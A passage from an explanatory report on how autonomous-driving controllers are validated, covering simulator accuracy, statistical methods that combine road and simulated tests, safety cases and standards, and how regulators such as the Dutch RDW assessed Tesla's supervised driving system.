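| Familiar room, obstacles at a turn | Modular | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room | End-to-end | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Unfamiliar room | Modular | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

For the end-to-end network, simulation showed failures in the familiar room that did not occur in real tests, and it missed real failures in the unfamiliar room. The first error is unlikely to be due to chance, but three runs per setting are too few to be sure of the second. On an easier track, every driver succeeded in every setting.

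Perception seems to be the main reason for the differences. When the researchers gave the modular program the true obstacle positions, it passed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality. The simulated car's movements were also inaccurate, with a left-turn radius 45% too small, but its path stayed close to the real one when the program had the correct positions. Tests of a toy-sized car in a room are weak evidence of how large these errors would be for a full-size car, but they show that a simulator can be accurate for one driving program and inaccurate for another on the same track.

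There is less evidence from full-size cars. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a simulator that uses a generative model to produce what the car would see next. Xiaomi tested six versions of its driving policy in the simulator and in real cars, and reports that the versions ranked the same way in both for hazardous lane changes and late braking. The correlations were −0.88 and −0.84, presumably negative because versions with better simulation scores had fewer real events.

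With only six versions, the first correlation is compatible with a true value from about 0.24 to 0.99, and the second with one from about 0.09 to 0.98. Ranking the versions correctly is also weak evidence that a simulator gets the crash rate right, because a simulator that showed a tenth of the real crashes for every version would still rank them perfectly.

*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) compares three policies for openpilot, a driver assistance system. The one trained only on recordings had the smallest error on recorded drives (0.361, compared with 0.369 and 0.394) but failed the closed-loop simulated tests. The other two were trained in simulators, and 500 users drove with them for about two months. This shows that simulator training can produce a steering system that is usable under human supervision. The road data don't include the policy that failed in simulation, so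 they don't show whether it would also have failed on the road.

### Using simulation to stretch road miles

A simulator can be useful even if its absolute numbers are wrong, provided that its errors are consistent. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, combine a small number of road drives with many simulated ones. They rebuild each of $n$ road events in a simulator and run the same driving policy in it, which gives pairs of a real result $F_i$ and a simulated result $G_i$. They also run $k$ further simulated events with results $G'_j$. The estimate of the real average is

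$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(F_i-\beta G_i)+\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta G'_j$$

The second sum uses the many simulated drives to get a precise average, and the first corrects it using the difference between real and simulated results. The constant $\beta$ sets how much weight the simulator gets. With the best choice, the variance of the estimate falls by the fraction

$$\frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2$$

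where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated results.

The test of driving through intersections used 138 pairs, each a road drive and its simulation, plus 781 further simulated drives. It measured the closest distance to another vehicle, and the correlation between the road and simulated distances was 0.995. The combined estimate was as precise as one from 807 road events alone, so the simulator replaced about five-sixths of the road testing.

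Simulation would probably improve crash estimates less, since small errors can decide whether two cars touch. With a correlation of 0.5 and the same numbers of drives, the 138 pairs would be worth only about 175 road events. In an experiment with a four-legged robot, the correlation was 0.07 and the simulator gave almost no benefit. If no crash has occurred on the road, there is no real crash to compare with the simulation. Luo and colleagues stress that their method estimates averages, and that rare, severe outcomes need separate tests.

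The method also requires the same events on the road and in simulation, which is a problem after a software update because the road data come from the old version. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by training a network to predict a test result from a description of the situation, using data from earlier software versions, other regions and simulators. The estimated failure rate is the average prediction for situations the new version will meet, plus the average prediction error in a set of real tests of that version. If the network predicts a 2% failure rate and the real tests fail one percentage point more often than predicted, the estimate is 3%.

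Errors in the old data don't bias the result, because the real tests correct for them. But old miles never count as miles driven by the new version. The largest reduction in variance that Luo and colleagues report for this method is 38.4%, which makes 1,000 new tests about as informative as 1,600 would be without it. This saving is worthwhile, but far too small to cut a requirement of a billion miles to a million.

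### What a simulator has to get right

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving. Only 61 measured more than one kind of agreement, such as both sensor data and driving behaviour. They warn that realistic images or real hardware don't by themselves show that a simulated test and a real one would have the same outcome.

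For a simulated crash rate to say something about the road, the simulator has to reproduce the following:

- how often each situation occurs where the car will drive, including rare ones
- how other road users behave, and how they react to this particular car
- what the sensors would record, closely enough that the controller makes the same decisions
- how accurately the car knows its own position
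- how the car steers and brakes
- the software and computer that the car will use, including delays

*In the Driver's Seat* notes that a simulator good enough for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception or hardware timing. This matters most for an end-to-end controller, because unrealistic reflections or shadows can directly change its steering.

Even if a simulator approximately meets all of them, its results need checking. Suppose a controller really crashes in one of every 10,000 test situations, and the simulator reports a false crash in one of every 1,000 safe ones. The simulated crash rate would then be about 11 times the real one. By the zero-event rule, showing that false crashes occur in fewer than one in 10,000 safe situations takes about 30,000 paired tests with no false crashes.

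Safe drives can't reveal the failures a simulator misses, so engineers have to test the simulator against real failures. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 10% of a controller's real failures, they would need 29 real failures, and the simulator would have to reproduce every one. They can collect some of these safely on a closed track with soft targets. After a major update, the controller may fail in different ways, and the old failures no longer show whether the simulator would catch the new ones.

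## What safety standards and regulators require before approval

Developers have to combine road miles and simulated tests with other evidence, because neither is enough to show that a new controller is safe. They usually do this in a safety case, a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Countries differ on whether anyone outside the company has to accept that argument before the cars go into service.

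### What a safety case contains

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's account of new UN rules, describes a safety case as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. The developer starts with a broad claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe as a driverless taxi in central Phoenix, in dry weather, at up to 45 mph", and splits it into narrower claims until a test, an analysis or a record can support each one. These narrower claims cover driving, brakes, maintenance, remote staff and how the company responds to a crash report.

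The arguments in a safety case explain why the evidence supports the claims, and they are easy to get wrong. For example, passing 10,000 simulated tests supports a claim about public roads only if the simulator's results carry over to those roads, which needs its own evidence. A good safety case also presents the evidence against its claims and explains why the remaining risk is tolerable.

### One claim: the car stops when the road is fully blocked

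This claim is too vague to test. A more precise version is that, at up to 50 km/h and within its operating limits, the car stops before any obstacle that leaves no gap wide enough to drive through, and stays stopped until a gap opens or someone redirects it. On a wet road, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs about 31 metres to stop from 50 km/h. The more precise claim has four parts, and results in earlier sections provide evidence against each.

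| Narrower claim | Evidence that would support it | Counterevidence from existing systems |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects the obstacle at least 31 metres away | Track tests with soft barriers, in rain and low sun | Waymo cars hit chains and gates |
| It plans to stop | Closed-loop tests with kinds of blockage withheld from training | TransFuser++ detected a vehicle across the road and planned to drive on at full speed |
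| It brakes in time | Tests on the computer the car will use, including delays | VAD with the CLRE optimiser took 232 milliseconds to compute a 50-millisecond step |
| It stays stopped until the way is clear | Records of long stops and requests for help | A remote worker wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals |

These failures happened in other systems, so they don't refute the claim for a new car, but they do show its developers what to test. The claim is false for TransFuser++, because it also drove into walls across the road in Fail2Drive.

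Suppose the developers retrain such a network on blocked roads, and it then passes 300 tests with new kinds of blockage. By the zero-event rule, its failure rate on blockages like those is below about 1%. If a car meets a full blockage once every 10,000 miles, it could still crash up to once per million miles. Human drivers have one police-reported crash per 304,000 miles from all causes, so blockages alone could cause crashes at almost a third of the human rate.

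The 300 tests also provide little evidence about blockages that nobody thought to include, such as a fallen power line. Developers can reduce the risk from these blockages by adding a separate braking system with its own sensor or lowering the car's top speed. They can also narrow the safety claim by keeping the car off roads where such blockages are likely. They should record any remaining risk in the safety case, along with a warning sign to monitor after launch, such as how often cars brake late for a blocked road.

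### What the standards ask of a learned component

Four documents deal with this kind of evidence. They are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, and none sets a maximum crash rate.

| Document | Scope | What it asks of a learned component |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | Safety cases for vehicles that drive without human supervision | Arguments covering training data, robustness and changes to the network, with independent assessment and safety indicators tracked in use |
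| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards that arise although nothing is broken | A search for the conditions that trigger unsafe behaviour, and evidence that unknown ones are rare enough |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI in road vehicles | Safety requirements for the network and its data, tests against them, and monitoring in use |
| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | Design and validation of Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles | Evidence that the component supports the safety goals of the whole vehicle |

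ISO 21448 is particularly relevant to learned driving systems because it covers crashes that happen while every sensor and processor is working normally. Traditional standards for faulty electronics don't cover these crashes. If a network drives a car into a wall, for example, ISO 21448 treats the cause as an insufficiency of the intended function and the wall as a triggering condition. Developers then have to reduce the risk from known hazardous situations and look for unknown ones.

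Many of these requirements don't depend on how the software works. Any developer can define operating limits, list hazards, and track failures after launch. But when the safety argument requires evidence about one part of the driving task, that evidence is harder to provide if a single network performs the whole task.

In a modular system, engineers can require the detector to find 999 out of 1,000 barriers at 31 metres and test it on recorded images. For an end-to-end controller that doesn't compute its path from its detections, passing this test wouldn't show that the car will stop. Engineers then have to specify how the car must drive and test that by driving. Such tests cost more, and it's harder to tell from a failure what to fix.

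Data requirements grow in the same way. For a traffic-light classifier, engineers can list the colours, distances, angles and weather that the training data should cover. For a network that makes every driving decision, the list has to cover the whole driving task. Ten factors with five values each make 9.8 million combinations. Developers can't collect data for all of them, so they have to argue that the network handles the missing ones. The Fail2Drive results give reasons to doubt that it does.

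Developers who replace the sign reader in a modular system can reuse much of the evidence about its brakes and path planner, provided they check how the parts interact. If a single network does the driving, retraining it can change its response to every hazard, so developers have to recheck the evidence for each claim about its driving. A safety layer with its own sensors and software makes this rechecking easier, because the safety argument for that layer stays valid when the network changes.

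### Who judges the evidence

The table summarises the rules for driverless cars. Tesla's supervised system comes under separate rules, described below.

| Rules | Who judges | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | The manufacturer; NHTSA can investigate later | Self-certification to vehicle standards | Crash reports and recalls |
| California | Department of Motor Vehicles; Public Utilities Commission for passenger services | Separate permits for testing and deployment | Collision reports; the state can suspend permits |
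| United Kingdom | The government, under a scheme planned for full operation in 2027 | Proof that the car can drive safely and legally without monitoring | Duty to share safety information; official incident inspectors |
| European Union | A national type-approval authority | Safety documents, an audit of the manufacturer, and tests | Reports on serious incidents and general performance |
| UN Regulation 185, not yet in force | A national type-approval authority | Safety case, audit and credible tests | Monitoring and incident reports |
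| China | Industry ministry with other national and local authorities | Admission to pilot schemes, with tests and designated roads | Monitoring and incident reports |

US federal law requires no approval before launch. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet the federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and airbags but don't test whether software drives well. NHTSA examined 81 of these standards to find out how they could apply to new vehicle designs. Sidley notes that federal law also requires standards to be specific and objective, so it would be hard to turn a safety case into a standard. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace state-by-state rules with a federal framework.

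After launch, NHTSA relies heavily on the crash reports described earlier. In 2026 it sought permission to keep collecting them for three more years, in a streamlined form focused on safety-critical information. Fewer reports of minor scrapes would make the counts easier to compare with police data, but minor collisions can be early signs of a fault.

California goes further than the federal government. Under the deployment rules it adopted in 2018, a company must state where and when its cars can drive, summarise its testing, and certify that it considers the cars safe for the public. The state can also suspend permits after a crash. In October 2023, the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after one of the company's driverless cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The department cited an unreasonable risk to the public and misrepresentation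 of safety information.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, rather than the person in the car, responsible for how an authorised car drives itself. It also makes withholding or falsifying safety information a criminal offence in some circumstances. The offence matters because the authorities depend on the company's data, as NHTSA's investigations have shown.

The EU's rules for driverless vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, include a rare numerical guide, suggesting that a manufacturer could aim for at most one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 50 km/h, that is one death per 500 million kilometres, a distance over which US drivers cause about 3.4 deaths. To demonstrate that rate directly with 95% confidence, a fleet would have to drive about 1.5 billion kilometres without a death. No manufacturer can do this before launch, so in practice the authority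 has to judge the manufacturer's argument that the vehicle is safe enough.

### The new UN rules

The UN vehicle forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving in June 2026. Its parent body, the UN Economic Commission for Europe, says they prevent fragmented national approaches (UN News, 2026). One is a global technical regulation, which the US and China can use although they don't take part in the UN's system of mutual approvals. It doesn't change national law by itself. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says each signatory is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of it, and to give reasons if it can't. Sidley thinks the US almost certainly won't copy the text into its regulations.

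The other, Regulation 185, is for countries that recognise one another's approvals. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026), it will take effect at the end of January 2027, six months after July 30, 2026, unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

Both require a system to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. But the global regulation sets no numerical limits. It requires that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", which no fleet can guarantee. The rules rely more on the safety case, company audits and monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that collects the forum's documents.

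This flexibility lets authorities judge very different systems, but it makes the result depend on which authority is judging. At a meeting recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), Switzerland asked whether the rules on an authority's expertise also apply to countries that accept another country's approval. The UK replied that they apply only to the country that grants the approval. One authority's mistake could therefore put a car on the roads of many countries.

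The rules also leave technical questions about AI open. A separate UN group plans to submit a reference document on AI in vehicles in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Until then, an authority assessing a single driving network will find more detail in voluntary standards such as ISO/PAS 8800.

China told the forum that its national rules build on the global draft and add more detailed provisions. It has so far approved cars in stages. In December 2025, its industry ministry approved the first two Level 3 models, which can drive themselves on designated roads but need a driver ready to take over. Robotaxi companies also need permits from the cities where they operate.

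### What the Dutch authority examined

On April 10, 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority RDW approved Tesla's FSD (Supervised) for use in the Netherlands. Electrek (2026) reports that the approval falls under UN Regulation 171, which covers systems that steer and control speed while a driver supervises. Tesla also used an EU procedure for new technology because some of the system's functions went beyond existing rules. The Finnish transport agency Traficom explains that an applicant under this procedure has to show that the technology provides at least the same level of safety as the existing requirements.

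RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 18 months of assessment. RDW spent over 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads, including in busy city traffic and extreme weather, and carried out more than 1,000 test runs. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with FSD and compared the test cars with recent Teslas that didn't have it. Its data experts checked how Tesla had collected the data and reviewed the company's statistical analysis.

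This is much more scrutiny than US federal law requires before launch, but 1.8 million kilometres is too short a distance to compare collision rates usefully. At the rate EVwire reported for manually driven Teslas in Europe, drivers would average about 0.9 collisions over that distance and have a 42% chance of having none. RDW's explanation doesn't include the results of the comparison, and RDW withholds some information as commercially sensitive. It must have based its conclusion largely on the test runs and other measures of driving, unless it used collision data from elsewhere.

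RDW's wording became more cautious after the decision. In April, RDW described the system as safer than other driver assistance systems because it monitors the driver continuously and strictly. In June, RDW called it "at least as safe" for the same reason. Equal safety is enough for approval, but it doesn't support a claim that FSD prevents crashes.

By June, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with FSD in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents", a term RDW doesn't define. At EVwire's rate for FSD across Europe, about three collisions would be expected over that distance, with a 6% chance of none. Either the Dutch fleet was lucky or unusually safe, or some collisions weren't counted as relevant. The distance is far too short to measure deaths, because even at the US death rate, drivers would have an 85% chance of covering it without killing anyone.

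### Changes after the approval

RDW kept its April decision under review. It required Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly, and it can investigate further or impose measures on the company. In November, it approved several changes Tesla had requested. One change cut the margin by which FSD can exceed a speed limit from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*).

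In a 50 km/h zone, that lowers the highest possible speed from 75 to 55 km/h. With a half-second reaction time and braking at 8 metres per second squared, the stopping distance falls from 38 to 22 metres. Tesla could make this improvement without improving the network's perception or planning. For almost seven months, the approved system could therefore drive much faster than the limit under a driver's supervision.

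The changes included a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving. dpa-AFX's *EU Delays Vote On Tesla's Assisted Driving System To December 15* (2026) attributes the renaming to regulators' concerns that the old name could mislead drivers. About a dozen EU countries have recognised the Dutch approval. EU-wide approval needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population. The responsible committee discussed the system twice without voting and planned to meet again on December 15, 2026.

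Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* reports that the European Commission confirmed in early December that Tesla has to make further safety-related changes before its driver assistance system can be approved across the EU. A rejection would also invalidate the national approvals, according to ecomento's *EU verschiebt Beratungen über Zulassung von Teslas Fahrassistenzsystem* (2026), which cites Reuters.

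The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, had objected soon after the April decision. ETSC's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) argues that some of the system's functions appear to exceed even the planned extension of Regulation 171. The group is most concerned about hands-off driving and manoeuvres the car starts by itself. RDW's safety argument depends on an attentive driver. Both features make it easier for the driver to stop paying attention, though neither proves that the system is unsafe.

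### Why supervised approval doesn't establish driverless safety

RDW assessed a car with a driver ready to correct it, so its tests, like Tesla's US crash record, don't by themselves show how often the software would crash without a driver's help. Engineers could estimate this by replaying takeovers in a simulator, though the estimate would be subject to the simulator errors already described.

RDW attributes much of the system's safety to its driver monitoring. Sensors check that the driver's eyes are on the road and hands are free to take the wheel. If the driver stays inattentive, the car issues warnings and eventually disables the system. This part of the argument does not apply to a car without a driver, so the developer would instead have to provide evidence that the car can handle its own failures, including a blocked camera or a computer fault, and stop safely without help.

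Evidence is also needed that the driver monitoring works. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reports that a US congressman asked NHTSA whether Tesla's does. RDW says the US and European versions of FSD aren't comparable, so the videos of sleeping drivers don't show that the European monitoring fails. For the same reason, Tesla can't simply use its billions of American miles as evidence for the European version.

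### How safe is safe enough?

Nidhi Kalra, who co-wrote RAND's mileage study, and David Groves argued for early deployment in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They modelled many possible futures, comparing deploying automated cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early deployment saved more lives in almost all of them, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades.

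Waiting for self-driving cars to become much safer than human drivers can lead to more deaths than deploying them earlier. As a simplified example, suppose a fleet takes over 10% of US driving, on which human drivers would cause about 3,500 deaths a year. If the fleet were 10% safer than human drivers, it would save about 350 lives a year. Holding it back for five years until the cars were 75% safer would therefore result in about 1,750 more deaths over that time, and more still if the developers needed experience on the road to improve the cars.

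However, a public backlash after an early crash could reverse this result. The 75% safer fleet would save about 2,640 lives a year. If the backlash delayed that fleet by more than eight months, the delay would lead to more deaths than the early start had prevented. Nobody knows how likely this is, but Cruise's loss of its permits shows that one crash can stop a company's driverless service.

Koopman objects to using average safety as the test. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) and, with William Widen, in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), he argues that reducing total harm doesn't justify shifting risk onto vulnerable people or driving negligently. Suppose human drivers would kill 800 vehicle occupants and 200 pedestrians, and a fleet would instead kill 400 of each. Total deaths would fall by 20%, but pedestrian deaths would double and only the occupants would benefit.

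Supporters of early deployment can reply that waiting also puts particular people at risk, namely those human drivers kill in the meantime. Regulators could require that no group becomes less safe, but not require a 75% improvement overall. This is reasonable if there are enough data for each group. For Waymo, the study by Kusano and colleagues found 92% fewer pedestrian injury crashes, so there is no sign that its cars shift risk to pedestrians.

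A new fleet has no such record. By the formula from the previous section, it would have to drive about 51 billion miles to show that it is 10% safer in terms of deaths. Regulators can't apply the 10% threshold at launch because they don't know which side of it the fleet is on. If they allow the fleet on the road anyway, they are relying on injury data, simulation and the safety case to predict its death rate. This is a serious practical problem for Kalra and Groves's proposal, and a bigger one for anyone who demands direct proof before deployment.

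Koopman and Widen want to hold a computer driver to the same duty of care as a human driver. A human who runs a red light and injures someone can't escape liability by pointing to years of careful driving, so under their standard a good overall safety record wouldn't excuse a computer driver's negligence either. A crash rate can also miss illegal driving that puts people at risk. Waymo's cars illegally drove past school buses that children might have been leaving, but Waymo reported no collisions from the fault, so its crash rate didn't get worse.

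Any large fleet will sometimes drive in ways that would count as negligent for a human. Banning a fleet that causes 80% fewer injuries than human drivers because of such errors would probably lead to more injuries. Courts and recalls can deal with the errors individually, but only if the company reports them and fixes them quickly. For the people put at risk, compensation after a crash is also a poor substitute for preventing it.

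The UK's Automated Vehicles Act requires the government to set safety principles that aim both for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and for better road safety overall. A fleet slightly safer than the average driver could improve road safety and still be less safe than a careful and competent driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones.
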